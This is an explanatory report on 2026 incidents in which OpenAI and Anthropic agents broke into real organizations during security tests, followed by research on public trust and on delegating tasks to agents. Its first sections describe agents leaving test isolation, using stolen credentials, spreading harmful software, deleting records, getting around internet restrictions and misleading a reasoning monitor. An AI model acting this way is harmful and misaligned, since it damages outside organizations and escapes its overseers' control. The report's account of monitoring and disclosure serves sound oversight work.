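Hugging Face was the first to disclose the incident, in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16. It told users that an autonomous AI system had accessed some internal datasets and credentials. It said it did not know which model was behind the attack and was still checking whether customers' data was affected. It had fixed the flaw, rebuilt the damaged systems and reported the attack to the police, and it advised users to replace their access tokens. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer concerned that the intruder might have accessed OpenAI's data.

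OpenAI connected its agents to the attack on July 20, when its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. On July 21, OpenAI (2026) publicly named its models as the cause. The disclosure was fast and frank about the main point, but two of its statements need qualifying in light of the August report. OpenAI wrote that its tests ran in a "highly isolated environment", although agents had been reaching the internet from its research systems since May. It also wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. This was true of the July 19 alert, but Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days before that.

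OpenAI then released further details slowly. Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that executives across the industry were demanding more information, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, had praised OpenAI's cooperation when it came forward. By July 25 he was calling for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense (ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*). When Hugging Face published a 23-page account, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its earlier post (Fortune, 2026). In one, it disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services.

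Some critics thought OpenAI was advertising. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quotes Marcus Hutchins, a security researcher, as saying that the July statement was "very obviously a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". OpenAI did describe its models' abilities in flattering terms. But as Willison (2026) argued at the time in *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, a stunt would have required Hugging Face to take part. The August report makes a stunt even harder to believe, because much of it is embarrassing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* adds that the agents had read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's own systems.

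The missed warnings are the most damaging part of the report. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although another team had seen it in May. If so, the people in charge had not connected the warnings when the company wrote its July statement, so it wasn't hiding them. That would count against its ability more than its integrity. METR, an independent evaluation group, published its own investigation of the agents' behavior the same day as the report.

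OpenAI shut down the research model, locked away its weights and stopped running the test. It also extended automated monitoring of agents' written reasoning to training and testing, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity. If they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. It says the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That may well be right, but staff did receive an alert on June 27 and let the test run, so the rule about pausing is probably the more important change.

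OpenAI says the incident did not affect customers' data. In its preliminary experiments, models running with ChatGPT's normal setup were over 100 times less prone to this kind of break-in. The incident is therefore weak evidence that an ordinary user's agent will attack anyone, but better evidence about how closely OpenAI was watching its own agents, which no customer could have checked.

### Anthropic's incidents and others that followed

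OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to search its own records, starting on July 23. By the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models had broken into real organizations during security tests. It notified the organizations it could reach on July 27 and published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on July 30. Two of the three organizations had not noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had not yet reached the third.

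The instructions for each test told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which built the tests, had left the connection open. In one case, the model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model put harmful software on a public site for about an hour. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's systems. In the third, an unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped when it identified the target as real.

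Anthropic argued in July that these were mainly operational failures, unlike OpenAI's, because its own models had not needed to break out of anything. It also expressed "cautious optimism" because its newest model had stopped by itself. By early September it had taken much of this back, writing in a longer assessment that it should not have made such strong claims about what its models believed from what they wrote. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model behind the harmful software each piece of evidence in isolation, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. When Anthropic reran the research model from points in its own transcript, the model usually continued the attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

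The September assessment also showed that the first search had missed a batch of tests, including one that involved a fourth break-in, in January. Anthropic disclosed that the model that attacked the company with the matching name had also downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records. Anthropic had not mentioned the downloads or deletions in July. It attributes the weaknesses of its first account to haste, which is plausible because it published that post a week after the search began.

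Anthropic paused outside security tests of unreleased models, and some internal tests, until it had new protections. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a monitor that blocks a model's attempt to leave its test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Outside testers must now confirm that the environment is sealed and tell the model what it may and may not touch. Anthropic had been running a company-wide security drive since April, with about 150 product engineers involved at one point, but it concedes that the drive had overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners.

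Meta soon reported that its models had also broken into real systems during testing, according to Axios. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during one of its tests. In this case the researchers had given the model internet access on purpose, and they found no resulting harm (eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*). Alabama has since subpoenaed OpenAI, California has sued it, and the European Union plans to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by the Russian outlet RBC.

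### Delay, candor and remedy

| Case | When the company knew | When the public knew | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT bug | March 20, 2023 | The same week | Users, then OpenAI |
| OpenAI's internal forum | By April 2023 | July 2024 | The New York Times |
| DeepSeek's database | January 2025 | January 29, 2025 | Wiz |
| Mixpanel | November 25, 2025 (OpenAI received the data) | November 26, 2025 | OpenAI |
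| Hugging Face break-in: OpenAI's role | July 20, 2026 | July 21, 2026 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three break-ins | July 24, 2026 | July 30, 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's fourth break-in | August 2026 | Early September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic's business systems | October 10, 2026 | By October 26, 2026 | Cathedral |

Companies usually went public within days or weeks of understanding what had happened. The clear exception is the forum intrusion, which executives decided not to disclose. Most of the delay came earlier, before the company, or the right people in it, knew. A company that advertises how quickly it disclosed a failure is therefore counting from the date that makes it look fastest. OpenAI took one day to admit its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but about eight weeks had passed since its staff first saw agents going online without permission. Anthropic's fourth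 break-in went unnoticed for about seven months.

Companies' first statements tended to understate the problem. OpenAI first reported that the ChatGPT bug had exposed chat titles, and only later disclosed that it had also exposed payment details. Its July statement on Hugging Face left out the earlier warnings, and Anthropic's July post left out the deleted records and an entire incident. These omissions don't prove bad faith, since investigations take time and early warnings help others protect themselves. But readers have reason to treat a company's first account as the minimum of what happened. OpenAI and Anthropic also deserve some credit, because the evidence against their early statements comes largely from their own later ones, while there is no comparable account from DeepSeek.

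The remedies mostly protect against future failures. Companies fixed the flaw, replaced credentials, dropped a supplier or added monitoring. The people and firms already harmed got much less, usually a notice and advice on what to change. OpenAI gave Hugging Face access to a program that offers its models to security teams, which is useful but well short of what Delangue had asked for. The plan in OpenAI's technical report covers security, monitoring, model training and incident response, but not compensation.

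Many of the failures also came through another company. Mixpanel held OpenAI's customer data, a contractor's system gave access to Mythos, Cathedral got into Anthropic through outside software, and Irregular built the tests from which Claude escaped. Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reports that incidents at all three developers involved the same testing company. People who choose an AI company for its reputation for being careful still depend on suppliers they may never have heard of.

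### What the record misses

This record includes only known failures, and several of them came to light by chance. Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 helped OpenAI recognize its own agents' work, and OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion or kept quiet about it, Anthropic's victims might still not know. Dragos found the stolen prompts only because it had planted credentials for thieves to use. Other thefts of this kind have probably gone undetected because nobody set a trap for them.

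Searches can also miss incidents. Anthropic's first search missed the January break-in because it did not cover the right tests. Anthropic later checked whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had reported in July, and one type of monitor missed the harmful software case. That type relies on reading the model's reasoning, and the model had insisted so strongly that it was in a simulation that the monitor treated this as true. The failures most likely to go unrecorded may therefore be those in which an agent's own account of its work is wrong.

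Public registers of AI incidents do not fill these gaps. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs one that classifies incidents from news articles. Its entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Company Systems During Security Tests* (2026) bases its classification on an article about Anthropic's own announcement. A failure would not appear in the register unless a company announced it or a journalist uncovered it.

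The number of known incidents is a poor way to compare companies. Anthropic has four break-ins by its agents on record partly because it looked for them, while a company that never searched would have none on record. The sudden cluster of incidents in summer 2026 is also hard to interpret, because agents had become much better at breaking into systems, but companies had also started checking, and some of the incidents they found had happened months earlier.

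Unusually, Anthropic reported how many test runs it had searched. The three incidents it disclosed in July involved six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. This rate comes from security tests in which the safeguards were off and the model was told to break into something, and it excludes the batch that the search missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no other cases as serious as the four it already knew about. This result is somewhat reassuring, but the scan relied on Claude to review the transcripts that a first pass had flagged.

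## What a security failure does to trust and to use

A company can lose much of the public's trust at once after a security failure, and winning it back takes years. People change their behavior far less. Research on older data breaches supports both points fairly well, but the evidence from the AI incidents of 2026 is weaker. Americans' opinion of AI worsened after OpenAI admitted in July that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but it had already been worsening for years, and ChatGPT kept gaining users.

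Before a security failure changes anyone's habits, people have to hear about it, judge whether the company was incompetent or dishonest, and revise their trust in that company and perhaps in others.

### Hearing about the failure

*Consumer Attitudes Toward Data Breach Notifications and Loss of Personal Information* (Ablon, Heaton and colleagues, 2016), published by the research organization RAND, reports a 2015 survey of about 2,000 American adults. In the survey, 26% recalled receiving a notice in the previous year that a breach had exposed their data. Of these people, 44% already knew about the breach, so company notices reach many people who have not heard the news elsewhere.

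OpenAI said the Hugging Face break-in did not affect its customers' data, so it had no reason to send such letters, and most people could learn of the break-in only from the news. The closest thing to a measure of awareness is a September Ipsos poll, described in Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), in which 69% of Americans said they had followed news about major AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. That is high for a policy story, but people often overstate how closely they follow the news, and someone could have followed this story without hearing about the break-in.

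### Why one failure outweighs a good year

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and Democracy*, argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. In an experiment he drew on, 103 college students imagined living near a large nuclear power plant, read 45 invented news items about the plant's management, and rated how strongly each would raise or lower their trust. Bad news had far more effect than good news. For example, students said a cover-up of a safety problem would greatly lower their trust, but a year without reported problems would raise it only slightly. The only good news with a substantial effect was that a board of local citizens and environmentalists would get legal authority to shut the plant down.

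Slovic offered several reasons. People notice accidents and lies because they are definite events, while good management mostly means that accidents don't happen. People also tend to find bad news more believable than good news. And once they distrust a company, they avoid contact that might change their minds. The experiment is modest evidence, since students were predicting their own reactions to a technology that many already feared. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002) later found, in *New Information and Social Trust*, that people's existing trust affects how they interpret new information, so the same failure may do less damage to a company that people already trust.

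Trust can fall more after a failure than it rises after a clean year even if observers don't overreact. Suppose that a careful company has a serious failure in 10% of years and a careless one in 50%, and that an observer starts out thinking a company is equally likely to be either. After each year, the observer multiplies the odds that the company is careful by the probability of that year's events for a careful company divided by their probability for a careless one. A failure multiplies the odds by 10%/50%, or one-fifth, which lowers the chance that the company is careful from 50% to 17%. A clean year multiplies the odds by 90%/50%, or 1.8, which raises the chance from 50% to only 64%.

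Recovery is slow for the same reason. Each clean year after the failure multiplies the odds of 1/5 by 1.8, so the chance that the company is careful rises to 26% after one year, 39% after two and 54% after three. It therefore takes three clean years to get back to even odds. Recovery is this slow only if failures are rare among careful companies. If careful companies failed in 40% of years and careless ones in 60%, one clean year would offset one failure.

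The example also assumes that every failure becomes public. When some stay hidden, a year with no reported failure is weaker evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company may have kept its failure secret. The table shows what happens if failures at careful and careless companies are equally likely to become public.

| Share of failures that become public | Belief that the company is careful after one quiet year, from even odds | Quiet years needed to return to even odds after a public failure |
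|---|---|---|
| All | 64% | 3 |
| Half | 56% | 7 |
| One in five | 52% | 19 |

In each row, one public failure still lowers belief from 50% to 17%. Several known AI incidents were discovered by chance, so the lower rows are probably more accurate than the first. It may therefore be reasonable for people to stay wary of an AI company even after several years without a public failure.

An observer can also lose too much trust by counting one mistake several times. The three break-ins that Anthropic reported in July 2026 all happened because one misunderstanding had left its tests connected to the internet. An observer who initially thought it 50% likely that Anthropic was careful would lower that to less than 1% if they counted the break-ins as three independent failures, but only to 17% if they counted them as one.

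### Incompetence or dishonesty

How much trust a company loses, and how it can win that trust back, depends on what people think went wrong. Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004) tested this in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*. Participants watched a recorded job interview with an accountant accused of filing an incorrect tax return for a client. Depending on the version, the accusation was that she had not known the tax rules well enough or that she had broken them on purpose to please the client. She then either apologized or denied responsibility.

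Apologizing repaired trust better than denial when the accusation was incompetence, but denial worked better when the accusation was dishonesty. Kim and colleagues explain that people expect even competent people to make mistakes sometimes, so someone who admits a mistake and promises to learn from it loses little trust. But people assume that an honest person would not cheat even once, so an apology for cheating confirms that the person is dishonest. In a second study, the participants learned afterward whether the accused person was guilty. If she was, they trusted her more when she had apologized than when she had denied the accusation.

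A company should be careful about concluding from this that denial works, because its failures leave records that investigators, courts or its own staff may later make public. The participants were also judging one stranger in a short video and had nothing at stake. Long-time users of a product know more about the company and may have more to lose.

Most of the AI failures of 2026 look like incompetence, and OpenAI mostly treated its own that way. It acknowledged that some early signs of unauthorized behavior should have led to a faster response, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked Hugging Face In July* (2026). This kind of admission worked in the experiment, but it works only if people accept that the failure was a mistake. Readers who think OpenAI knew its tests were not "highly isolated" when it called them that in July will see dishonesty, and the later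 admission will lower their trust further.

People also disagree about whether to blame the company or the machines. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said in Amanpour and Company's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026) that the story of machines going rogue was the wrong one and distracted from the real problem. This disagreement matters for trust because people who believe that a company ran a dangerous test badly have a reason to avoid that company, while those who believe that AI agents turn on their makers have a reason to avoid all AI agents.

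### Whether the blame spreads to other companies

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) found that people generalize more from an AI system's failure than from a person's. *Algorithmic Transference* reports 13 preregistered experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about government services such as deciding who gets benefits. Participants learned that an algorithm or a human official had made an error, then judged how likely another of the same kind was to err. The first error raised their estimate more for algorithms than for officials. The researchers attribute this to people seeing AI systems as much alike and humans as varied.

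This is the best evidence for spillover, but it concerns anonymous government algorithms. Customers may find it easier to tell ChatGPT from Gemini than one state's benefits software from another's. They may still have good reason to generalize from one company's failure to others, because companies train their models in similar ways and sometimes hire the same testing firm.

News coverage and companies' own statements encourage people to generalize from one security failure. According to Rowe (2026), in *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*, OpenAI said it expected such attacks to become more common as models got better at hacking. OpenAI was probably right, but the statement makes the break-in sound like a problem with the technology in general. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* covered the Hugging Face break-in alongside Anthropic's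 three cases and an agent that had invented false identities to trick people into installing harmful code.

A failure can also help competitors. *Data Privacy* (Martin, Borah and Palmatier, 2017) examined how investors responded to breaches affecting 414 listed companies. A breach at one company could hurt its rivals too, but the more severe it was, the more it hurt the breached company and the better its rivals did. Investors seem to expect some customers to switch when one company has clearly failed badly. That pattern would predict gains for Anthropic and Google from OpenAI's trouble in July, but Anthropic's own disclosure nine days later made it a poor alternative for customers leaving OpenAI.

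*When One AI Company Stumbles, Trust in All AI Suffers* (Trent, 2026) argues that failures at one AI company already reduce trust in the others, partly because most people treat AI as a single thing. The argument is plausible, but the figures don't establish it. Trent cites an Anthropic survey in which 15% of respondents trusted AI companies, but YouGov conducted it months before the incidents. Low trust in every company at one moment could also have many causes. Establishing the effect would require evidence that trust in companies with no failure fell soon after another company had one.

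An August 2026 CNBC and Generation Lab poll of Americans aged 18 to 34 hints at how little people distinguish between AI companies. More than three in four did not trust Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to act responsibly with AI, and about 70% distrusted OpenAI's Sam Altman and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg (The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026)). If respondents had judged each leader by his company's record that summer, Altman should have done clearly worst. But Amodei is much less famous than the other two, and some respondents may have said they didn't trust him because they didn't know who he was. The News International gives no earlier figures, so the poll cannot show whether the July disclosures changed anything. Amodei has called the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" and traced it to decades of skepticism about large institutions.

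### What customers do after a breach

Only 11% of the people in the RAND survey who had received a breach notice stopped dealing with the company. 77% were highly satisfied with its response, and 62% accepted an offer of free credit monitoring. However, respondents were answering from memory, and the survey covered all kinds of organizations, including some that are hard to leave, such as hospitals.

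Sales records suggest a bigger effect. Janakiraman, Lim and Rishika (2018), in *The Effect of a Data Breach Announcement on Customer Behavior*, studied individual purchases at a retailer that sold through several channels, such as shops and a website. The breach exposed only some customers' information, so the researchers compared how those customers' spending changed after the announcement with how other customers' spending changed. This comparison removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as the season or a sale. The exposed customers' spending fell by about a third relative to the others'. Many also moved their shopping to channels that the attackers had not reached, and the most loyal customers cut back least.

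The two studies are compatible, because a customer can spend much less without leaving. The retail study has better data on behavior but covers only one company. It also measures how people reacted when their own information was exposed. The Hugging Face break-in exposed nothing belonging to ordinary ChatGPT users, so they would probably react less than the retailer's customers did.

The shift between channels may be the more useful lesson for AI. A person who keeps asking ChatGPT questions but disconnects it from their email is doing roughly what those shoppers did. A security failure ought to make people cautious in this way, but a count of weekly users would not show the change.

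Spillover could also keep people from switching. Someone who concludes from OpenAI's failure that every AI company is careless sees no better company to switch to, so they can only stay or use less AI. Market shares can therefore stay stable even when distrust is widespread.

### American opinion after July 2026

The September poll by Reuters and Ipsos found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest since the pollsters began asking in March. Only 11% thought it was positive. 73% said AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society.

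The three-point rise is weak evidence because chance alone could explain it. The September poll covered 1,277 adults and had a margin of error of 3 points. If August's poll had a similar margin, the margin for the difference between them is about 4 points. Even if the break-in caused the entire rise, about one adult in 33 would have changed their mind.

The August and September responses also can't be used to measure the effect of the original news, because OpenAI named its models as the cause on July 21 and people who answered in August could already have heard. At most, the change between the two months reflects what came out in between. In late August, OpenAI published its full report, and METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, when earlier accounts had suggested one or two (Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking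 incident* (2026)). Days before the September poll began, International Business Times reported on warning signs from two months before the break-in.

Any of several other events in those weeks could have moved opinion by a few points. A researcher left Anthropic over fears that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and AI companies themselves called for slower development, according to Reuters. Meta agreed in late August to pay up to $17 billion to settle a lawsuit over social media's effects on young users, according to The News International. Communities were fighting new data centers, and the campaign for the November midterm elections was under way.

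Opinion of AI was also falling before the incident. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in March that Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. In June, Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reported that 53% of Americans feared AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. The Pew Research Center found that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI has risen from 37% in 2021 to more than half. One would therefore expect the decline to continue after July even if nobody had heard of the Hugging Face incident.

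In December, 52% of Americans told Reuters and Ipsos that AI was bad for humanity, up from 47% in August (Lenta.ru's *Больше половины американцев назвали ИИ вредным для человечества* (2026)). This is a larger rise, on a different question, and it came almost entirely from Democrats, who went from 49% to 60% while Republicans went from 49% to 47%. The break-in could have affected Democrats more, but a simpler explanation is an election campaign in which their party promised tighter control of AI. Lenta.ru also cites recent failures in transport and banking systems as background to the poll. The partisan gap in reputation had already widened before the incident, by May, for Nvidia, TikTok and X as well as for OpenAI, Axios reported.

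In October, ABC News, *The Washington Post* and Ipsos asked 2,545 adults about specific dangers of AI. According to KTRH's *Poll Shows Americans Wary Of AI's Impact On Society* (2026), 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure systems, more than the 65% who feared significant job losses. Of the available results, this one best fits the idea that the summer's incidents raised concern, since jobs have usually been Americans' main worry about AI. But there is no earlier figure to compare it with, and criminals using AI to break into systems could explain the worry just as well.

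The same poll found that 57% thought AI was bad for society, but this does not establish a rise from September's 39%. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five surveys and found that the choice of answers strongly affects the result. In a Pew survey that offered a middle option, 37% took it. All five surveys found more negative than positive views, so the overall negative balance is secure even though the exact levels are not comparable. In October, 64% of Americans also said that AI was developing too fast (Bull, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

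None of these polls seems to have asked about the Hugging Face break-in by name, which would have been the most direct test, but two surveys could still come close. The Annenberg Public Policy Center finished its summer survey on July 19, two days before OpenAI named its models, and had asked many of the same people the same questions in early spring. If it asks them again, it can see who changed their minds and compare that with the change between spring and summer. The National AI Opinion Monitor was collecting responses when the disclosure came, so its researchers could compare people who answered before and after July 21. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) also provides a useful baseline from a May survey question on whether AI companies "respond quickly when their products cause harm".

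### Use after July 2026

ChatGPT had just under a billion weekly users at the end of July, according to leaked internal figures reported in PCWPlus' *A ChatGPT új felhasználói rekordja valójában az AI őrület lassulásának előjele*. By November, OpenAI was reporting 1.2 billion. Users did not leave en masse after the disclosure, since ChatGPT gained roughly 200 million weekly users in the four months that followed.

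These numbers don't rule out an effect from the incident. Growth might have been faster without it, and the story may have received less attention outside the United States, where most ChatGPT users live. OpenAI was also about seven months behind its target for reaching a billion, but that delay built up before July, so it had some other cause.

Market shares are also hard to interpret. ChatGPT's share had already fallen below 50% by June as more people chose Gemini (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*), so a further loss in the autumn could be part of the same trend. Many people had also stopped comparing chatbots by September, when MediaPost's *OpenAI Loyalty Settles In, Reshapes Advertising, Marketing Funnel* (2026) reported that consumers were settling into routines with a preferred one.

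American surveys mostly cover the period before the incident. Ipsos (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported in August that 24% of Americans used AI tools often, up from 17% the previous fall. The decline in near-daily use that the Annenberg Public Policy Center found also came before OpenAI's admission, so the incident cannot have caused it.

More than 40 companies and other organizations reacted by joining an alliance, launched by Nvidia, to share open technology for defending software and agents. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face had been unable to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's best models to defend itself and had turned to Chinese ones. These companies worried about being refused help in an emergency, so their concern was as much about depending on AI developers as about security.

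### Winning trust back

Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen (2005), in *Stealing thunder*, had people read about a company's crisis that either the company or a reporter revealed first. People found the company more credible when it had revealed the crisis itself, and those who found it more credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe. The test was small and artificial, but the result fits the work on integrity, because a company that volunteers bad news gives up something to be honest.

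OpenAI got only part of this advantage in July, because Hugging Face had announced the attack five days before OpenAI named itself. OpenAI kept its promise, made that month, to publish a technical report for everyone. But the report left out the most striking number, which was how many agents had taken part in the attack. That figure came from METR, and OpenAI confirmed it, according to the Washington Examiner. An outside investigation published alongside a company's own account can make the news worse and still help the company in the long run, because readers no longer have to take the company's word.

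In September, OpenAI went beyond public statements by pausing the training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models while it checked new network controls. It also disclosed in the announcement that another agent had found a way around its internet restrictions (International Business Times, *OpenAI Pauses Training Of Its Most Capable Models, Details New Incident*, 2026). That month, it also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

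A sacrifice persuades people that a company is careful to the extent that a careless company would avoid making it. Suppose, to continue the example, that a careful company would pause its training after finding such a problem 60% of the time and a careless one 20%. A pause then triples the odds that the company is careful. If a failure had lowered people's estimate of the probability that the company is careful to 17%, the pause would raise it to 38%, almost as much as two clean years would. The true percentages are unknown. If lawsuits and regulators would have forced even a careless company to stop, the pause is little evidence that the company is careful.

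A safety measure that sets a developer back can also frighten people. Someone who hears only that OpenAI has stopped training its best models, or has shelved one that failed its tests, may reasonably conclude that something is wrong with them. The public learned of the pause and the new incident in the same announcement, so a poll could not easily separate credit for the pause from alarm.

Anthropic announced on November 30 that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that no incident had prompted the decision. Six weeks is a sacrifice for a company in a close race, but the delay may help safety less than it helps Anthropic's reputation. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* that it would postpone dangerous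 capabilities by a median of two to three days, partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues.

American opinion of AI was no better in December than before these acts, but that hardly counts against them, since few people may have heard of them and Anthropic's was only days old. Slovic's students would probably have been hard to impress anyway. Only giving outsiders the power to shut the plant down strongly raised their trust, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each decided for themselves when to stop and could also decide when to start again.

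### Does punishing disclosure reward secrecy?

It is reasonable to worry that companies will learn to hide failures if the public punishes every company that admits one. If admitting a failure lowered trust in a company by 10 points and being caught hiding one lowered it by 30, a company would lose less trust on average by keeping quiet whenever the chance of getting caught was below one in three. Two of the three organizations in Anthropic's July disclosure had not noticed that a Claude model had broken in, so the chance may well be lower than that for failures of this kind. If it were one in ten, admitting a failure would preserve more trust on average only if being caught hiding it lowered trust by more than ten times as much as admitting it.

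Secrecy also changes what an observer should infer from a public failure. In the earlier example, careful companies fail in 10% of years and careless ones in 50%. If careful companies disclose every failure but careless ones hide four out of five, both kinds have a public failure in 10% of years, so an observer can't use one to tell them apart. If careless companies hide nine out of ten, a public failure should raise the observer's belief that the company is careful from 50% to 67%.

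Forgiving everything that a company admits would also be a mistake, because the company could then be careless without losing trust, as long as it confessed. People can avoid both problems by judging the failure and the disclosure separately. The failure is evidence about the company's ability, and should count according to how serious and avoidable it was. The decision to reveal or hide it is evidence about integrity. By this standard, OpenAI's decision not to tell the public about the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum should reduce trust in the company more than the small amount of damage suggests. The break-ins by Anthropic's models should reduce trust in Anthropic somewhat less than the same number of break-ins normally would, since the company went looking for them when nobody had accused it of anything.

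In the RAND survey, nearly nine in ten people stayed with a company after it told them it had lost their data. A company that expects to lose most of its users by admitting a failure is probably overestimating how many would leave.

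## Which tasks people will hand to an agent

Many people would let an AI agent do much of the work in everyday tasks, but most want to give final approval before it spends their money or contacts someone for them. They are most willing to hand over travel planning and routine messages, and least willing to hand over anything to do with their emotions. How much they trust the agent predicts their willingness to delegate better than any other factor researchers have measured. But some of their reluctance has little to do with trust, because people enjoy certain tasks or think a human should do them.

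### Motivation, difficulty, risk and trust

Lubars and Tan (2019), in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*, explained people's willingness to delegate tasks to AI by four factors. Motivation is how much a person enjoys the task, wants to get better at it or thinks it important. Difficulty covers the effort, expertise, creativity and social skill the task takes. Risk covers how likely failure is, how much harm it would do and whether someone would have to answer for it. Trust covers whether the person believes the AI can do the task and will protect their interests, and whether they need it to explain its actions.

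In one study, American workers recruited through the website Mechanical Turk each rated one of 100 tasks, from cleaning the house to diagnosing cancer. They chose how to divide the task: the person does it alone, the person leads with the AI's help, the AI leads with the person's help, or the AI does it all. About half the participants imagined doing the task themselves, and the others imagined asking someone else to do it. Among the 992 usable answers, the most common choice was for the person to lead with the AI's help, and no task averaged close to full automation.

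Belief in the AI's ability had the strongest correlation with willingness to delegate, at 0.52 for people's own tasks and 0.59 for tasks they would give to someone else. Belief that the AI would protect their interests came next, at 0.48 and 0.52. People were less willing to delegate tasks that needed social skills (about -0.3) or creativity (-0.22 and -0.29). Risk and motivation had no significant correlation after correction for multiple tests.

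The result for risk is surprising, but the study was poorly suited to detecting an effect. Each person rated only one task, so the study couldn't show whether the same person grew more cautious as the risk rose. The trust result may also be inflated, because agreeing that an AI can "reliably complete the task" is already close to agreeing to let it do the task, and people answered both questions within the same five minutes. Even the highest correlation leaves about two-thirds of the variation in answers unexplained.

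Motivation seems to matter for some tasks. People rated reading bedtime stories to their child 4.8 out of 5 for enjoyment or meaning, and scheduling a business meeting 2.6. They thought scheduling the meeting was riskier, yet they were much more willing to delegate it (3.0 on the four-step scale, against 1.8 for the stories). Only five people rated each task, so this is more an illustration than a finding. The study predates ChatGPT by more than three years, so its participants had never used anything like today's agents.

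### Nine areas of everyday life

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults between April and July 2026 about tasks in 45 scenarios, five in each of nine areas of life. Each person rated one randomly chosen scenario per area, which produced 2,601 evaluations. The main question was how much of the task people would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, on a scale from 0 (none) through 2 (a moderate amount) to 4 (the entire amount).

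| Area | Average preference for automation (0–4) | Examples of the tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | Booking flights and hotels, making a packing list |
| Communication | 2.37 | Drafting messages, scheduling appointments |
| Learning | 2.26 | Practicing a language, making flashcards |
| Household | 2.09 | Adjusting heating and lighting, finding recipes |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | Tracking a budget, canceling unused subscriptions |
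| Workplace | 1.96 | Preparing expense claims, reviewing job applicants |
| Physical health | 1.95 | Tracking medication, suggesting causes of symptoms |
| Creative work | 1.93 | Editing videos, drafting stories |
| Mental health | 1.51 | Keeping a journal, finding ways to cope with stress |

The averages for eight of the nine areas are within half a point of each other. The exception is mental health, where 32% of answers were "none", compared with 16% overall. People were more divided on personal finance than you would guess from its average, since 19% wanted no automation and 17% wanted the AI to do everything.

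In many of the scenarios, a mistake would do little harm. The travel tasks include making a packing list, planning a commute, finding a restaurant and tracking lost baggage. In personal finance, only managing subscriptions would commit any money, and no scenario has the agent pay a bill or move savings. The ranking therefore shows more about where people welcome help than about where they would give an agent authority over something consequential.

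Wheeler and colleagues used a regression model to find out what predicted these preferences. The model accounts for the correlation among each person's nine answers and adjusts for the area of life and people's backgrounds. The table shows the change in preference associated with a one-point rise in each factor when the others stay the same.

| Factor | Change in preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
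| Trust in the agent to do this task | +0.473 | 0.420 to 0.526 |
| Wanting the AI to lead if it works with a human | +0.200 | 0.140 to 0.260 |
| Having used AI for this task before (yes or no) | +0.164 | 0.075 to 0.253 |
| Expecting to save money | +0.074 | 0.034 to 0.113 |
| Worry that life would become less fulfilling | -0.077 | -0.120 to -0.034 |
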